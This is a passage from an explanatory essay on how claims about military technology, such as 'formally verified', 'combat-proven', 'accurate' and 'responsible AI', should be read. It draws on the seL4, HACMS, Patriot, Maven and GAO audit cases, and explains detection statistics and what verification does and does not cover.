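The sociologist MacKenzie (1991) argued in *The fangs of the VIPER* that the controversy revealed a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. He later distinguished two meanings in *Proof and the computer* (1996). A formal proof is a sequence of steps that each follow a rule of logic, so a machine can check it. A rigorous argument is the kind that most mathematicians write, and it succeeds when it convinces other experts. Cohn used the formal meaning, as did Brock and Hunt. Under the looser meaning, RSRE could say that careful reasoning combined with exhaustive simulation amounted to a proof. In the abstract of a talk, *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof* (2003), MacKenzie refers to "the first litigation centering on the meaning of mathematical 'proof'".

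The ambiguity explains part of the dispute, but it does not justify the advertisement. A rigorous argument also has to cover every case, and RSRE had not shown that its test patterns did. Carlisle's best point was that nobody had found a design error, but makers of ordinary chips can offer the same sort of evidence, and Charter had paid for more than that.

### DARPA's drone and helicopter

DARPA later put verified software on two aircraft, both research demonstrations, and hired people to attack it. The work was part of its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which began in 2012. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who had each managed the program, described it in *The HACMS program* (2017).

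In a baseline test of a commercial quadcopter, attackers could cut off the operator's ground station and take over the drone in flight. The researchers then rewrote the flight software in a language that prevents common memory errors. They proved that the new system ignored malformed or unauthenticated messages and that valid messages from the radio reached the motor controller. They did not prove that the drone would fly well or determine its position correctly. An attack team given six weeks and the full source code found no security flaws.

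The other aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers installed seL4, a verified kernel, on its mission computer. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs may use which memory and devices. seL4 kept the critical software separate from a partition running ordinary, unverified camera software. DARPA gave the attackers control of that partition at the start, though a real enemy would have had to break into it first. The attackers could not get out of the partition in six weeks.

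*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on a helicopter before and after it was modified. In 2013 the attack team gained enough control of the original helicopter to crash it or send it anywhere. In February 2017 the modified version flew with a safety pilot aboard while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. Most of the helicopter's software still had no proof of correctness, but the engineers protected the aircraft by proving the correctness of the part that confined the rest.

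Some journalists turned this into a much broader claim. Hartnett (2016), in Quanta Magazine, described "key parts" of the helicopter's computer system as "unhackable with existing technology", but the headline, *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed*, omitted both qualifications. A 2015 New Scientist story on seL4 was headlined *Unhackable kernel could keep all computers safe from cyberattack*. The properties the researchers proved would not stop an enemy from jamming the radio, stealing an operator's key or sending false GPS signals.

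Fisher told Quanta that the attackers' failure was consistent with the theorem but that it was good to check. The check was worthwhile because attackers can try things the model leaves out, and so test assumptions that the proof cannot. But six weeks of failed attacks cannot rule out a flaw that a better-funded team would find, so the two kinds of evidence are more useful together.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

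The seL4 developers have been unusually open about the limits of their proof. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. Earlier use of the kernel had uncovered 16 defects, and verification uncovered 144 more, which is strong evidence that the work improved the code as well as its reputation.

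In 2009 the developers assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of hand-written assembly code were correct. They also assumed that the kernel managed the processor's caches correctly. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) later extended the proof to the compiled machine code for one type of processor, so users of that version no longer had to trust the compiler. Devices that write directly to memory must still be trustworthy or under hardware control. The proof that one program cannot read another's secrets does not cover timing channels, in which a program infers secrets from how long operations take.

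The assumption about hardware turned out to be false for many processors. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel chips that let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. The theorem about seL4 was still valid, but the kernel's developers had to add a workaround for the affected chips.

The seL4 kernel's proofs apply only to particular processors and configurations. A supplier can truthfully advertise a product as "built on the formally verified seL4 kernel" even if the product uses an unverified configuration. The supplier's own applications, which run on top of the kernel, need separate evidence.

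### Bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers still found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

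Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system. Three were in specifications, including one that omitted a guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once. Two were in the verification tools, one of which could report that a program had passed when the prover had crashed.

The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. Such bugs are common in unverified systems, so the proofs evidently worked where the developers had applied them. Most of the bugs were at the edges of the proofs, in code that a reader might assume "formally verified" includes. The researchers also built a testing tool for those edges that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs, so developers can find many such errors with little effort once they know where the proof stops.

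### What tools can prove about neural networks

Developers can write down what a kernel should do, but nobody can do this for most neural networks, so verification tools prove narrower properties. The most common property is robustness to small changes. If x is an image and ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel, the tool tries to prove that every image within ε of x gets the same label as x.

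A hypothetical network takes two pixels, a and b, and labels an image "vehicle" if 2a − b is positive. If a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and each may change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4, or 0.6, so no permitted change can alter the label. Real networks are much harder to analyze because they contain units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on. Each unit has two modes, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification tools calculate upper and lower limits for each unit, which lets them rule out most combinations without checking each one.

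Formal verification can also prove simple rules about a neural network's inputs and outputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU units and took five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The paper proved, for example, that within a specified range of positions and speeds, a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. The result is useful because the inputs have plain physical meanings and people can state what the right advice is.

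Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. Their annual competition has included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, though the test covered only very small changes to the image. Whatever the network's size, the mathematical model being verified still differs from the computation a machine performs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) found altered images that changed a network's label even though a verifier had certified that this was impossible. The verifier had not properly accounted for how computers round numbers.

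Robustness is also different from accuracy. A network that labels every person a combatant is perfectly robust, since no change to the image alters its answer. To prove that a network "correctly identifies a combatant", engineers would need a formula that picks out the images showing one. No such formula exists, and more computing power would not produce one. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on their role, what they are doing and whether they are trying to surrender. A farmer and a fighter who both carry rifles may look identical in a drone's image, in which case no rule that uses only the pixels can classify both correctly.

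Engineers can prove other things about a system that contains such a network, for example that the software never sends a release command to a weapon unless it has received an operator's confirmation. That could be a valuable safeguard, but a buyer who hears that an AI targeting system is "formally verified" needs to know that the proof covers the confirmation signal, not target identification. Suppliers have to rely on statistical testing for the identification.

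### Making proofs cheaper

Formal verification has remained rare because it is expensive. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Developers also have to redo proofs when the code or the specification changes. A team like Kessel Run, which released an update every few hours, could not wait for specialists to redo the proofs each time.

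DARPA's PROVERS program aims to let ordinary software developers and systems engineers use these methods with little disruption to their work. According to BAE Systems' *DARPA Awards FAST Labs $6m PROVERS Contract* (2024), the company is to supply a military system for demonstrating the tools under a $6 million contract, and its engineers will give feedback on the tools' usability. Its technical manager, Daniel Mitchell, expected the work to help critical systems "remain free of certain defects and vulnerabilities". The word "certain" makes this claim more accurate than most of those made for VIPER. The contract covers a research demonstration, so it is not evidence about any fielded system.

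AI has reduced the effort needed for proof much faster than most specialists would have expected when PROVERS began. Language models can now write long proofs, and a proof checker, a comparatively small program, checks each step. If a step is false, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes AI-written proofs that connect a 1990 theorem about switching networks to a chip design, with every link checked by machine. VIPER's designers wanted such an unbroken chain but lacked the resources to finish it. The same collection includes machine-checked proofs of several deep results in number theory, such as Chen's theorem, that no public proof library had contained.

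The project's working rules came out of practical failures, including hallucinated results, plausible but wrong designs, and measurements quoted beyond their scope. A proof checker can catch a hallucinated step in a proof, but not a design that solves the wrong problem or a summary that overstates a measurement.

*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* presents automatic checking as a reason people will no longer need to review code. That is true only if the specification is right and the checking software interprets it as intended. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (November 2026) shows how hard this can be. AI agents built verified checkers for the results of solvers, the programs that do much of the automatic reasoning in verification. Two of the checkers accepted the same 3,710 queries from 20 code packages written for Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs.

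The verification depended on a formal definition of the intermediate language into which Verus translates programs. The definition failed four of the six independent reviews it went through before the developers settled on it, although the automatic validator had reported full success every time. Reviewers found that the definition admitted false axioms, which someone could use to prove false statements. In the fourth round they built a complete exploit, in which two parts of the software split a specially written symbol differently, so a false query was both validated and certified.

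The developers fixed the weakness only after independent reviewers found it. They made both parts follow the same rules for splitting symbols and added a permanent test that compares the two parts. The test has found no disagreements on the project's own files or on two million generated inputs.

The label "formally verified" may also become less informative as proofs become easier to produce. When a proof took years of specialist labor, a supplier had good reason to choose a property worth proving. Now a supplier can easily prove something trivial, such as that a targeting program never divides by zero, and still advertise the program as formally verified. A buyer can tell whether the proof covers anything important only by reading the specification and the assumptions, even when AI wrote the proof.

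## "Proven" and "accurate"

Nobody can prove mathematically that software recognizes a missile launcher, so suppliers have to offer test results instead. Advertisers usually reduce those results to "proven", meaning that somebody tried the system and it worked, or to "accurate", often with a percentage. Either word can be true of a system that fails most of the time in the conditions where a unit will use it.

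### Demonstrations, tests and combat

Around 2020, a rocket destroyed a tank on an Army training range in North Carolina. It was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which reprints part of a Bloomberg article. "It showed us the art of the possible," said Colonel Joseph O'Callaghan, who led his unit's AI targeting work.

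A staged demonstration can show that a system works at least once, but it reveals very little about how often. If a supplier films ten attempts with a system that works half the time, the chance of at least one success is 99.9 percent, and the supplier can publish only a successful attempt.

In a developmental test, engineers repeat the trial under conditions they control, and they know the right answer each time, so they can calculate how often the system fails and work out which conditions cause the failures. But the system's operators may be skilled engineers, and the test may not include anyone trying to defeat it. An operational test adds ordinary soldiers, a realistic mission and often a team playing the enemy. It can show whether a unit can do its job with the system. Its usual weakness is that it has few trials, because missiles, ranges and soldiers' time are expensive.

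"Combat-proven" sounds stronger than any of these because the enemy and the stakes are real. Good performance in combat can be better evidence than any test if somebody recorded what happened. But nobody controls the conditions in combat, and often nobody can find out afterwards whether the system did what its crew thought it did.

In its latest annual report, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, plans to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to draw on data from all of them. It also expects to rely on simulation, because live tests of every combat scenario are not feasible, and it wants testers to keep checking simulations against physical results. These changes should expose flaws while they are still cheap to fix. But buyers told that a system is "tested" will have more reason to ask which results came from soldiers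 in the field and which from the supplier or a computer model.

### What twenty successes show

Suppose an interceptor hits its target in 20 out of 20 trials. The supplier may advertise a 100 percent success rate, which correctly describes the trials. To see what this result implies about future shots, let p be the true chance that each shot fails. If the trials are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰.

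An interceptor that fails 14 percent of the time, or about one time in seven, would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 20 trials. Twenty straight successes therefore rule out failure rates above about 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but the test does not establish that.

To rule out a failure rate above 10 percent, testers need 29 trials without a failure. To rule out a rate above 1 percent, they need 299. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate. One failure in 20 trials raises that limit from 14 percent to about 22 percent.

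The calculation assumes that the supplier has reported every trial and that the trials are independent, unlike the vehicles filmed in convoys in the earlier detector example. However many times a system succeeds against a slow target, it may still fail against a fast one.

### The Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War

Patriot is a fielded air-defense system, made by Raytheon, that the Army first bought to shoot down aircraft. In early 1991 it became the first system to defend against ballistic missiles in combat, when Iraq fired Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American forces, once put its record at 33 for 33, and President George H. W. Bush put it at 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*

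The official figures then fell for a year and a half. Most of the dates below come from *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* by Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), who were on a panel of scientists that the American Physical Society appointed to examine the dispute.

| Date | Success rate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| During the war | 100% | Early public statements |
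| March 1991 | 96% | The overall official rate |
| May 1991 | 69% | The overall official rate |
| April 1992 | 59% | The overall official rate, after the Army redid its analysis |
| April 1992 | 25% | Warheads the Army had high confidence that Patriot destroyed or disabled |
| September 1992 | 9% | Engagements with strong evidence of a kill, according to GAO |

Patriot crews engaged about 44 Scuds, so 25 percent is about 11 warheads and 9 percent is four. The published summary of GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) describes the 9 percent inconsistently, in one place as a share of Patriot launches, which would be about 14 missiles, and in another as a share of engagements. Sullivan and colleagues give a count of four, which fits the second reading.

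GAO counted two kinds of evidence as strong: a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing that the Scud slowed sharply and shed debris after the intercept. The evidence for the Army's other seven high-confidence kills was weaker, such as tracking data showing that a Patriot came close. GAO did not conclude that Patriot had destroyed only four warheads. According to the report's subtitle, the data did not exist to say conclusively how well Patriot had performed.

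### Why the crews and the Army counted too many kills

The crews had good reason to think they were succeeding. A Patriot of that period exploded near its target and sprayed metal pellets, which were likely to destroy a warhead only within about 5 to 10 meters. A symbol on the operator's screen showed that the missile had exploded at about the expected time. But the Patriot office's chief engineer told GAO that the fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance, too far away to do much damage, and the system would still record a kill. Television viewers saw the explosions too, and also thought the Patriots were succeeding.

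Iraq had lengthened the Scuds' fuel tanks and lightened their warheads to extend their range, and the modified missiles tended to break up as they fell, surrounding the warhead with debris. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed as duds. If a Patriot had engaged them, the Army would have counted the same behavior as evidence of a kill.

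Better records might have settled the matter, but Patriot units did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because the Army feared they would cause malfunctions. Instead, according to *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony for GAO, one main source for the Army's claim of 70 percent was a spreadsheet that an official had compiled from telephone calls to keep colleagues up to date. In several cases, crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

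The other source was a draft study of damage on the ground. It assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless somebody found damage, although some units had not looked. For Saudi Arabia, it relied on one engineer who spent 24 days there and reached each site days or weeks after the impact, often after people had filled in the crater. A photograph supposedly showing a disabled warhead showed a fuel tank.

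The errors from the misleading symbol, the dud and the unsearched desert all made Patriot look better. The scorers also had an interest in the result. They were officials from the Patriot program office and related Army offices, and the Army paid Raytheon $520,000 for supporting analysis.

Major General Jay Garner told the committee that the Army knew Patriot had been operationally successful but lacked scientific proof, because it had been fighting a war, not running a test range. His point about the war is fair. Before August 1990, Patriot could not engage the modified Scud, and the Army had only three of the improved missiles it needed. Davis credited the Army and its contractors with adapting the software in less than a week and getting about 600 improved missiles to the region by the end of January. They delivered a missile defense quickly, as promised, but combat then had to serve as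 its operational test, with almost no instruments to record the results.

### The argument over the videotapes

George Lewis and Theodore Postol, two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined tapes shot by television crews. In most of the intercept attempts they could see, the Patriot exploded far from the Scud. Lewis and Postol (1993) criticized the Army for ignoring this unclassified evidence.

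The main objection was that news cameras are too slow. They record 30 frames a second, and a Scud falling at 2 kilometers a second travels about 70 meters between frames, so a camera cannot measure a miss of 10 meters. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reports that specialists from universities, industry and government told the auditors that such tapes could not show how many Scuds Patriot had hit or missed. The specialists also said that a single camera cannot measure depth and that broadcasters might have spliced the tapes. GAO looked at some of the videos but relied on these opinions and did no technical review of its own.

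Lewis and Postol's method avoids much of this problem because it looks only for very large misses, so it could rule out many hits but not confirm any. They used the distance the Scud moved between two frames as a ruler, and called an attempt a clear miss only if the explosion first appeared at least three of those lengths from the Scud. The Scud could have moved up to one length between the explosion and the frame that first showed it. If the explosion appeared exactly three lengths behind, the Patriot must therefore have missed by at least two lengths, or about 140 meters at that speed. A camera looking from an angle makes the miss look shorter, but it shortens the ruler in the same proportion.

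Sullivan and colleagues examined the technical challenges to the video analysis and found them "largely wanting". They also found that the Army's scores and the video scores could not both be right. They did not calculate a success rate of their own, and they could not see the Army's classified scores for individual engagements. The dispute continued after their article. Robert Stein, who had been a manager at Raytheon, replied at length in the same journal with Kantelis and Zimmerman (*Response to Science & Global Security Article*, 1999).

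Patriot's defenders also made an argument that did not depend on video. A Scud warhead carried enough explosive to demolish a house, they said, yet about 30 Scuds came down in inhabited parts of each country without destruction on that scale, so Patriot must have stopped many of them. The committee answered that many of the warheads the Army claimed as kills had landed in the desert, the sea or thinly populated areas. Israel had searched its impact sites quickly and systematically, and Moshe Arens, its former defense minister, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over the country.

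The wartime claims that Patriot was nearly perfect were wrong by the Army's own later account. The evidence against the final figure of 59 percent is also strong, though it does not show that Patriot never destroyed a warhead.

### Misses, false alarms and rare targets

The Army's success rate left out false alarms. According to the committee, crews fired at least 45 percent of the war's 158 Patriots at debris or false targets, and the assessment that Davis reviewed did not mention how many missiles had been fired or what harm the false targets had done. A false alarm can waste a scarce missile or, much worse, cause a battery to shoot down friendly aircraft, as Patriot batteries did in 2003.

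Software that looks for targets in images can miss a launcher that is there or raise an alarm when there is none. Operators can usually trade one error for the other by changing the confidence score required for an alarm. A single "accuracy" figure, the share of all answers that are right, combines the two errors and also depends on how common targets were in the test.

A hypothetical detector finds 90 percent of the launchers it is shown and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of images without one. Here is how it would perform on three sets of 10,000 images.

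| Images with a launcher | Launchers found | False alarms | Accuracy | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 92.5% | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 95% | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 95% | 2% |

The software is identical in all three rows. Its accuracy rises slightly as launchers become rarer, while its alarms go from almost always right to almost always wrong. A supplier who tests on the first set can truthfully report that 95 percent of alarms are correct. An analyst searching a large, mostly empty region would get results closer to the last row.

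A program that always answers "no launcher" would be 99 percent accurate on the second set, which is higher than the real detector's accuracy, but it would never find a launcher. To judge a detector, a buyer therefore needs its rates of missed targets and false alarms, the number and source of the test images, and an estimate of how often targets will appear in use.

### The Air Force's overconfident software

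Even separate error rates apply only to conditions like those of the test. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program did well when the developers gave it data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When they gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, he said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

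Simpson was more worried that the program had reported 90 percent confidence in those answers, which made it "confidently wrong". Its calibration, or how closely its reported confidence matched how often it was right, had broken down along with its accuracy. An analyst who saw "90 percent" beside a marked target would expect nine out of ten such marks to be correct. Learned models calculate these scores from patterns in their training data, and a score can stay high even when new images are unlike any in that data. Testers need to check the score along with the rest of the output, because it isn't independent evidence that the output is right.

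Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The usual remedy is more varied data, but the military often has plenty of images from one angle and few from any other, and it cannot photograph Chinese or Russian missiles at will. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images made from real ones. Testers must also judge whether those images are realistic enough.

The episode illustrates well how performance can collapse, but it is weak evidence about military AI in general because it rests on one official's brief account of one research demonstration, now five years old. Simpson did not give the number of images or define what counted as a right answer, so the 25 percent figure has some of the same gaps as the figures in a supplier's brochure.

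### Maven's accuracy figures

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to military users, starting with software that finds objects in drone video. The system has since been fielded, and several figures about it are public. A week after combat trials began, the software was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

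The next widely quoted figure was lower. In February 2024 Bloomberg published test results for Maven and for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that had used Maven heavily. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time and the analysts 84 percent, according to a summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Much of Maven's training data came from deserts, and its success rate was lower elsewhere.

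The tests may have used different objects, sensors and definitions of success, so their results don't show that Maven got worse. The comparison with analysts is more informative because it concerns the same kind of task, but it leaves out false alarms and how much imagery each side could cover.

The military wants the software mainly for its coverage. In 2022, a satellite company's chief technology officer estimated that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Suppose 1,000 launchers are spread evenly through a month of imagery and analysts have time to look at 5 percent of it. If they detect 84 percent of the launchers in the images they review, they would find 42, while software that detects 60 percent and covers all the imagery would find 600. But someone would have to check every alarm, and enough false ones would overwhelm the analysts again. Whether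 60 percent is a poor result or a very useful one therefore depends on the missing false alarm rate.

By 2026 the Pentagon had made Maven central to its operations. The version most people use is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines the detections with other data and lets a user select a target, choose a weapon and order a strike. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that it become a formal program with stable funding by the end of the fiscal year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Every regional command was already using it that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). By September it had more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use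 Maven Smart System* (2026). By then it had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the department's AI chief in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

The best evidence for Maven's claims concerns speed and staffing. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes an assessment of the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises in 2023 and 2024. It found that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had used more than 2,000. In exercises, at least, Maven appears to have delivered the staffing savings its supporters promised. CSIS also reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before.

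Neither figure measures how many targets were correctly identified. CSIS describes Maven as speeding up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no current rate of misses or false alarms. Human analysts are still responsible for checking the software's labels, and they may catch many errors. To know how many, a buyer would need test results for the analysts and the software working together at wartime speed.

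An accuracy figure for "Maven" would not mean much, because the platform now includes language models that answer questions and suggest courses of action as well as software that labels images. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should stop debating military "AI" as one thing, since a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another. Test results may not carry over either. Showing that an image detector finds tanks provides no evidence that a language model has summarized a report correctly. The paper adds that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without further scrutiny, which makes it easier for a result about one component to become a reputation for the whole product.

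### A headset, a navigation device and a late fighter

Some claims fail for the simpler reason that the product does not suit its intended users. The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is a headset for close combat that overlays digital information on a soldier's view. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that after eight years and three acquisition efforts, the program has yet to deliver a capability that soldiers can use in operations. The first two versions, nearly 10,000 headsets in total, fell short of soldiers' needs, and the Army is sending them to storage, except for some it may use for testing.

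Ten thousand headsets is far more than anyone needs to learn whether soldiers can fight in one. GAO contrasts this with the practice of successful commercial companies, which test prototypes in the setting where customers will use them and make their largest investments only after the design has passed. The headset could display useful information and still fail validation, because a soldier also has to be able to wear it, see through it and trust it in a firefight. The Army plans to start again with a prototyping program called Soldier Borne Mission Command.

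By contrast, the Army's DAPS navigation device lived up to its name, at least compared with the receiver it replaced. The Army tested it before approving full production, so buyers could compare it with a real alternative while they could still change their minds.

The definition of success can matter as much as the test. The F-35, a fielded fighter that relies heavily on software, completed the last phase of its original development program in March 2024, more than a decade late. To improve punctuality, the program paid its contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in incentive fees for "on-time" delivery. But GAO found that a contractor could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee. Anyone who took the fees as evidence of punctuality would have overestimated how many aircraft arrived on schedule.

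Officials can also refuse to accept a system on the basis of its plans when it has not shown what it can do. In April 2026, the Space Force canceled OCX, a software-based replacement for the ground system that controls GPS satellites. The program had cost more than $7 billion over 13 years, and the Space Force no longer had confidence that it could deliver enough in time. Canceling it was expensive, and some advanced features of satellites already in orbit will go partly unused.

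### How failures become public

These cases do not show how often military technology falls short of its claims, because nobody picked them at random. Congress asked GAO to discuss waste, so GAO's report describes wasteful programs. Simpson chose the Air Force example to warn an audience about brittle software. Patriot attracted years of scrutiny because a president had praised it based on explosions that millions of people saw on television. Most weapons get no such attention, and programs that meet their requirements rarely lead to hearings or news coverage.

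Public reports of successes are selective too. Suppliers publish the demonstrations that worked, and commanders talk about the exercises that went well. Secrecy hides both successes and failures. Counting only the public failures would therefore overstate how often systems disappoint, while counting only the public successes would understate it. Nobody outside the programs can calculate by how much.

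A better estimate would start from a list of systems chosen before their performance was known, such as every program that entered operational testing in a given year. DOT&E's annual totals come closest to this, but they mostly cover large programs, and many AI products are too small or too new to appear in them.

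## "Responsible" and "safeguarded"

"Responsible" usually describes how people intend to behave, whereas an accuracy figure describes what a system did in a test. Testers can check a supplier's claim that its detector finds 90 percent of vehicles by running the detector, but they can't check a claim to develop AI responsibly that way, so the buyer has to look for records of what the supplier's staff did. "Safeguarded" can refer to anything from a sentence in a company's terms of service to a program that blocks certain requests.

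Commitments about conduct can still be useful. If a company commits to monitoring its software after delivery, an auditor can ask for the logs a year later. But the company could keep that commitment and still have software that works badly, such as a detector whose weekly logs show that it misses half the trucks.

### Five principles, six tenets and 64 lines of effort

The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020.

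| Principle | What the department undertakes |
|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and stay answerable for the AI they build and use |
| Equitable | Staff take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation |
| Reliable | Each system has well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness within them |
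| Governable | People can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off |

The last two principles come closest to describing properties of a system. Testers could measure how long an operator takes to shut down a drone, for example. But the principles set no thresholds, so two programs with very different failure rates could both be called "reliable".

In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense issued a memo with six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, troops' trust in the AI they use, development and purchasing, the requirements for each system, cooperation with allies and industry, and the workforce. A 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, divided the work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each one to an office. Unlike the principles, these can be finished, so an auditor can count how many have been.

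The plan also gave a commercial-sounding reason for the whole effort. As GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) summarizes it, Responsible AI builds trust to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. This reasoning is sensible if the trust comes from good test results, not just from the label.

### GAO's survey of ten projects

The same audit is the most detailed public check on whether the department kept its commitments. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out multistep tasks with little supervision. They were at different stages, some early, so the answers do not describe ten fielded systems. The survey ran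 from June 12 to August 14, 2025, and GAO's descriptions of the projects were current through March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

Four of the ten respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. Testers verify a system against its requirements, so a program can endorse the tenets and still give its testers no requirement based on them to check. For the vehicle detector, such a requirement might be that the software record every alarm an analyst rejects and that the supplier report the rejection rate each week.

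But the four had not broken a rule. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described the tenets as something the department had "signaled that should be implemented". The tenets were set out in a memo, which has less force than a department instruction. Most of the projects had also taken at least initial steps to follow them, and nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.

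Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Not knowing may only mean that nobody has written the plan yet if the project is at an early stage, but later on it would be a serious gap, because test results for learned systems go out of date.

Six respondents said that their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said that they had not. Offices that identified risks had at least looked for them, which is what Haddon-Cave wanted from a "risk case" after the Nimrod disaster. The survey does not show whether the other four have harmless projects or did not look for risks, so their answers are not necessarily more reassuring.

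The survey shows that these gaps exist in some projects, but GAO warned that the ten cases cannot be generalized to the department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026 and probably had more. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. GAO did not draw them at random, so that range does not apply.

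The findings about the central program do not depend on the sample:

- In April 2026, four years after the plan, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished.
- The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It has no charter, and GAO considers it at risk of lapsing again.
- The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, also reported. Officials thought it unlikely that they would fill the rest during a reorganization.

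Officials from four components told GAO that during the council's gap they had run into problems that colleagues elsewhere could have helped with. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) highlights two other complaints from the survey. The Marine Corps could not get the department's Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force found that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. The Air Force's complaint is more troubling for assurance because only suppliers can provide the missing evidence.

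The shortage of Responsible AI staff undermines any argument that a system must be sound because the department has a Responsible AI program. The services' test agencies still test the department's AI, and people who have never read the tenets could test a project well.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem. The department agreed to both by email, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by October 22. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on older recommendations, still open in May, about AI collaboration and its AI workforce.

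### What "Responsible AI" has meant since January 2026

Respondents answered GAO's survey before the department changed the meaning of "Responsible AI." In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force. Under the strategy, Responsible AI includes using models "free from usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military applications. A usage policy is a supplier's list of what customers may not do with its product. Hegseth also made "model objectivity" a main criterion for buying AI and told the department's AI office to bring existing guidance into line.

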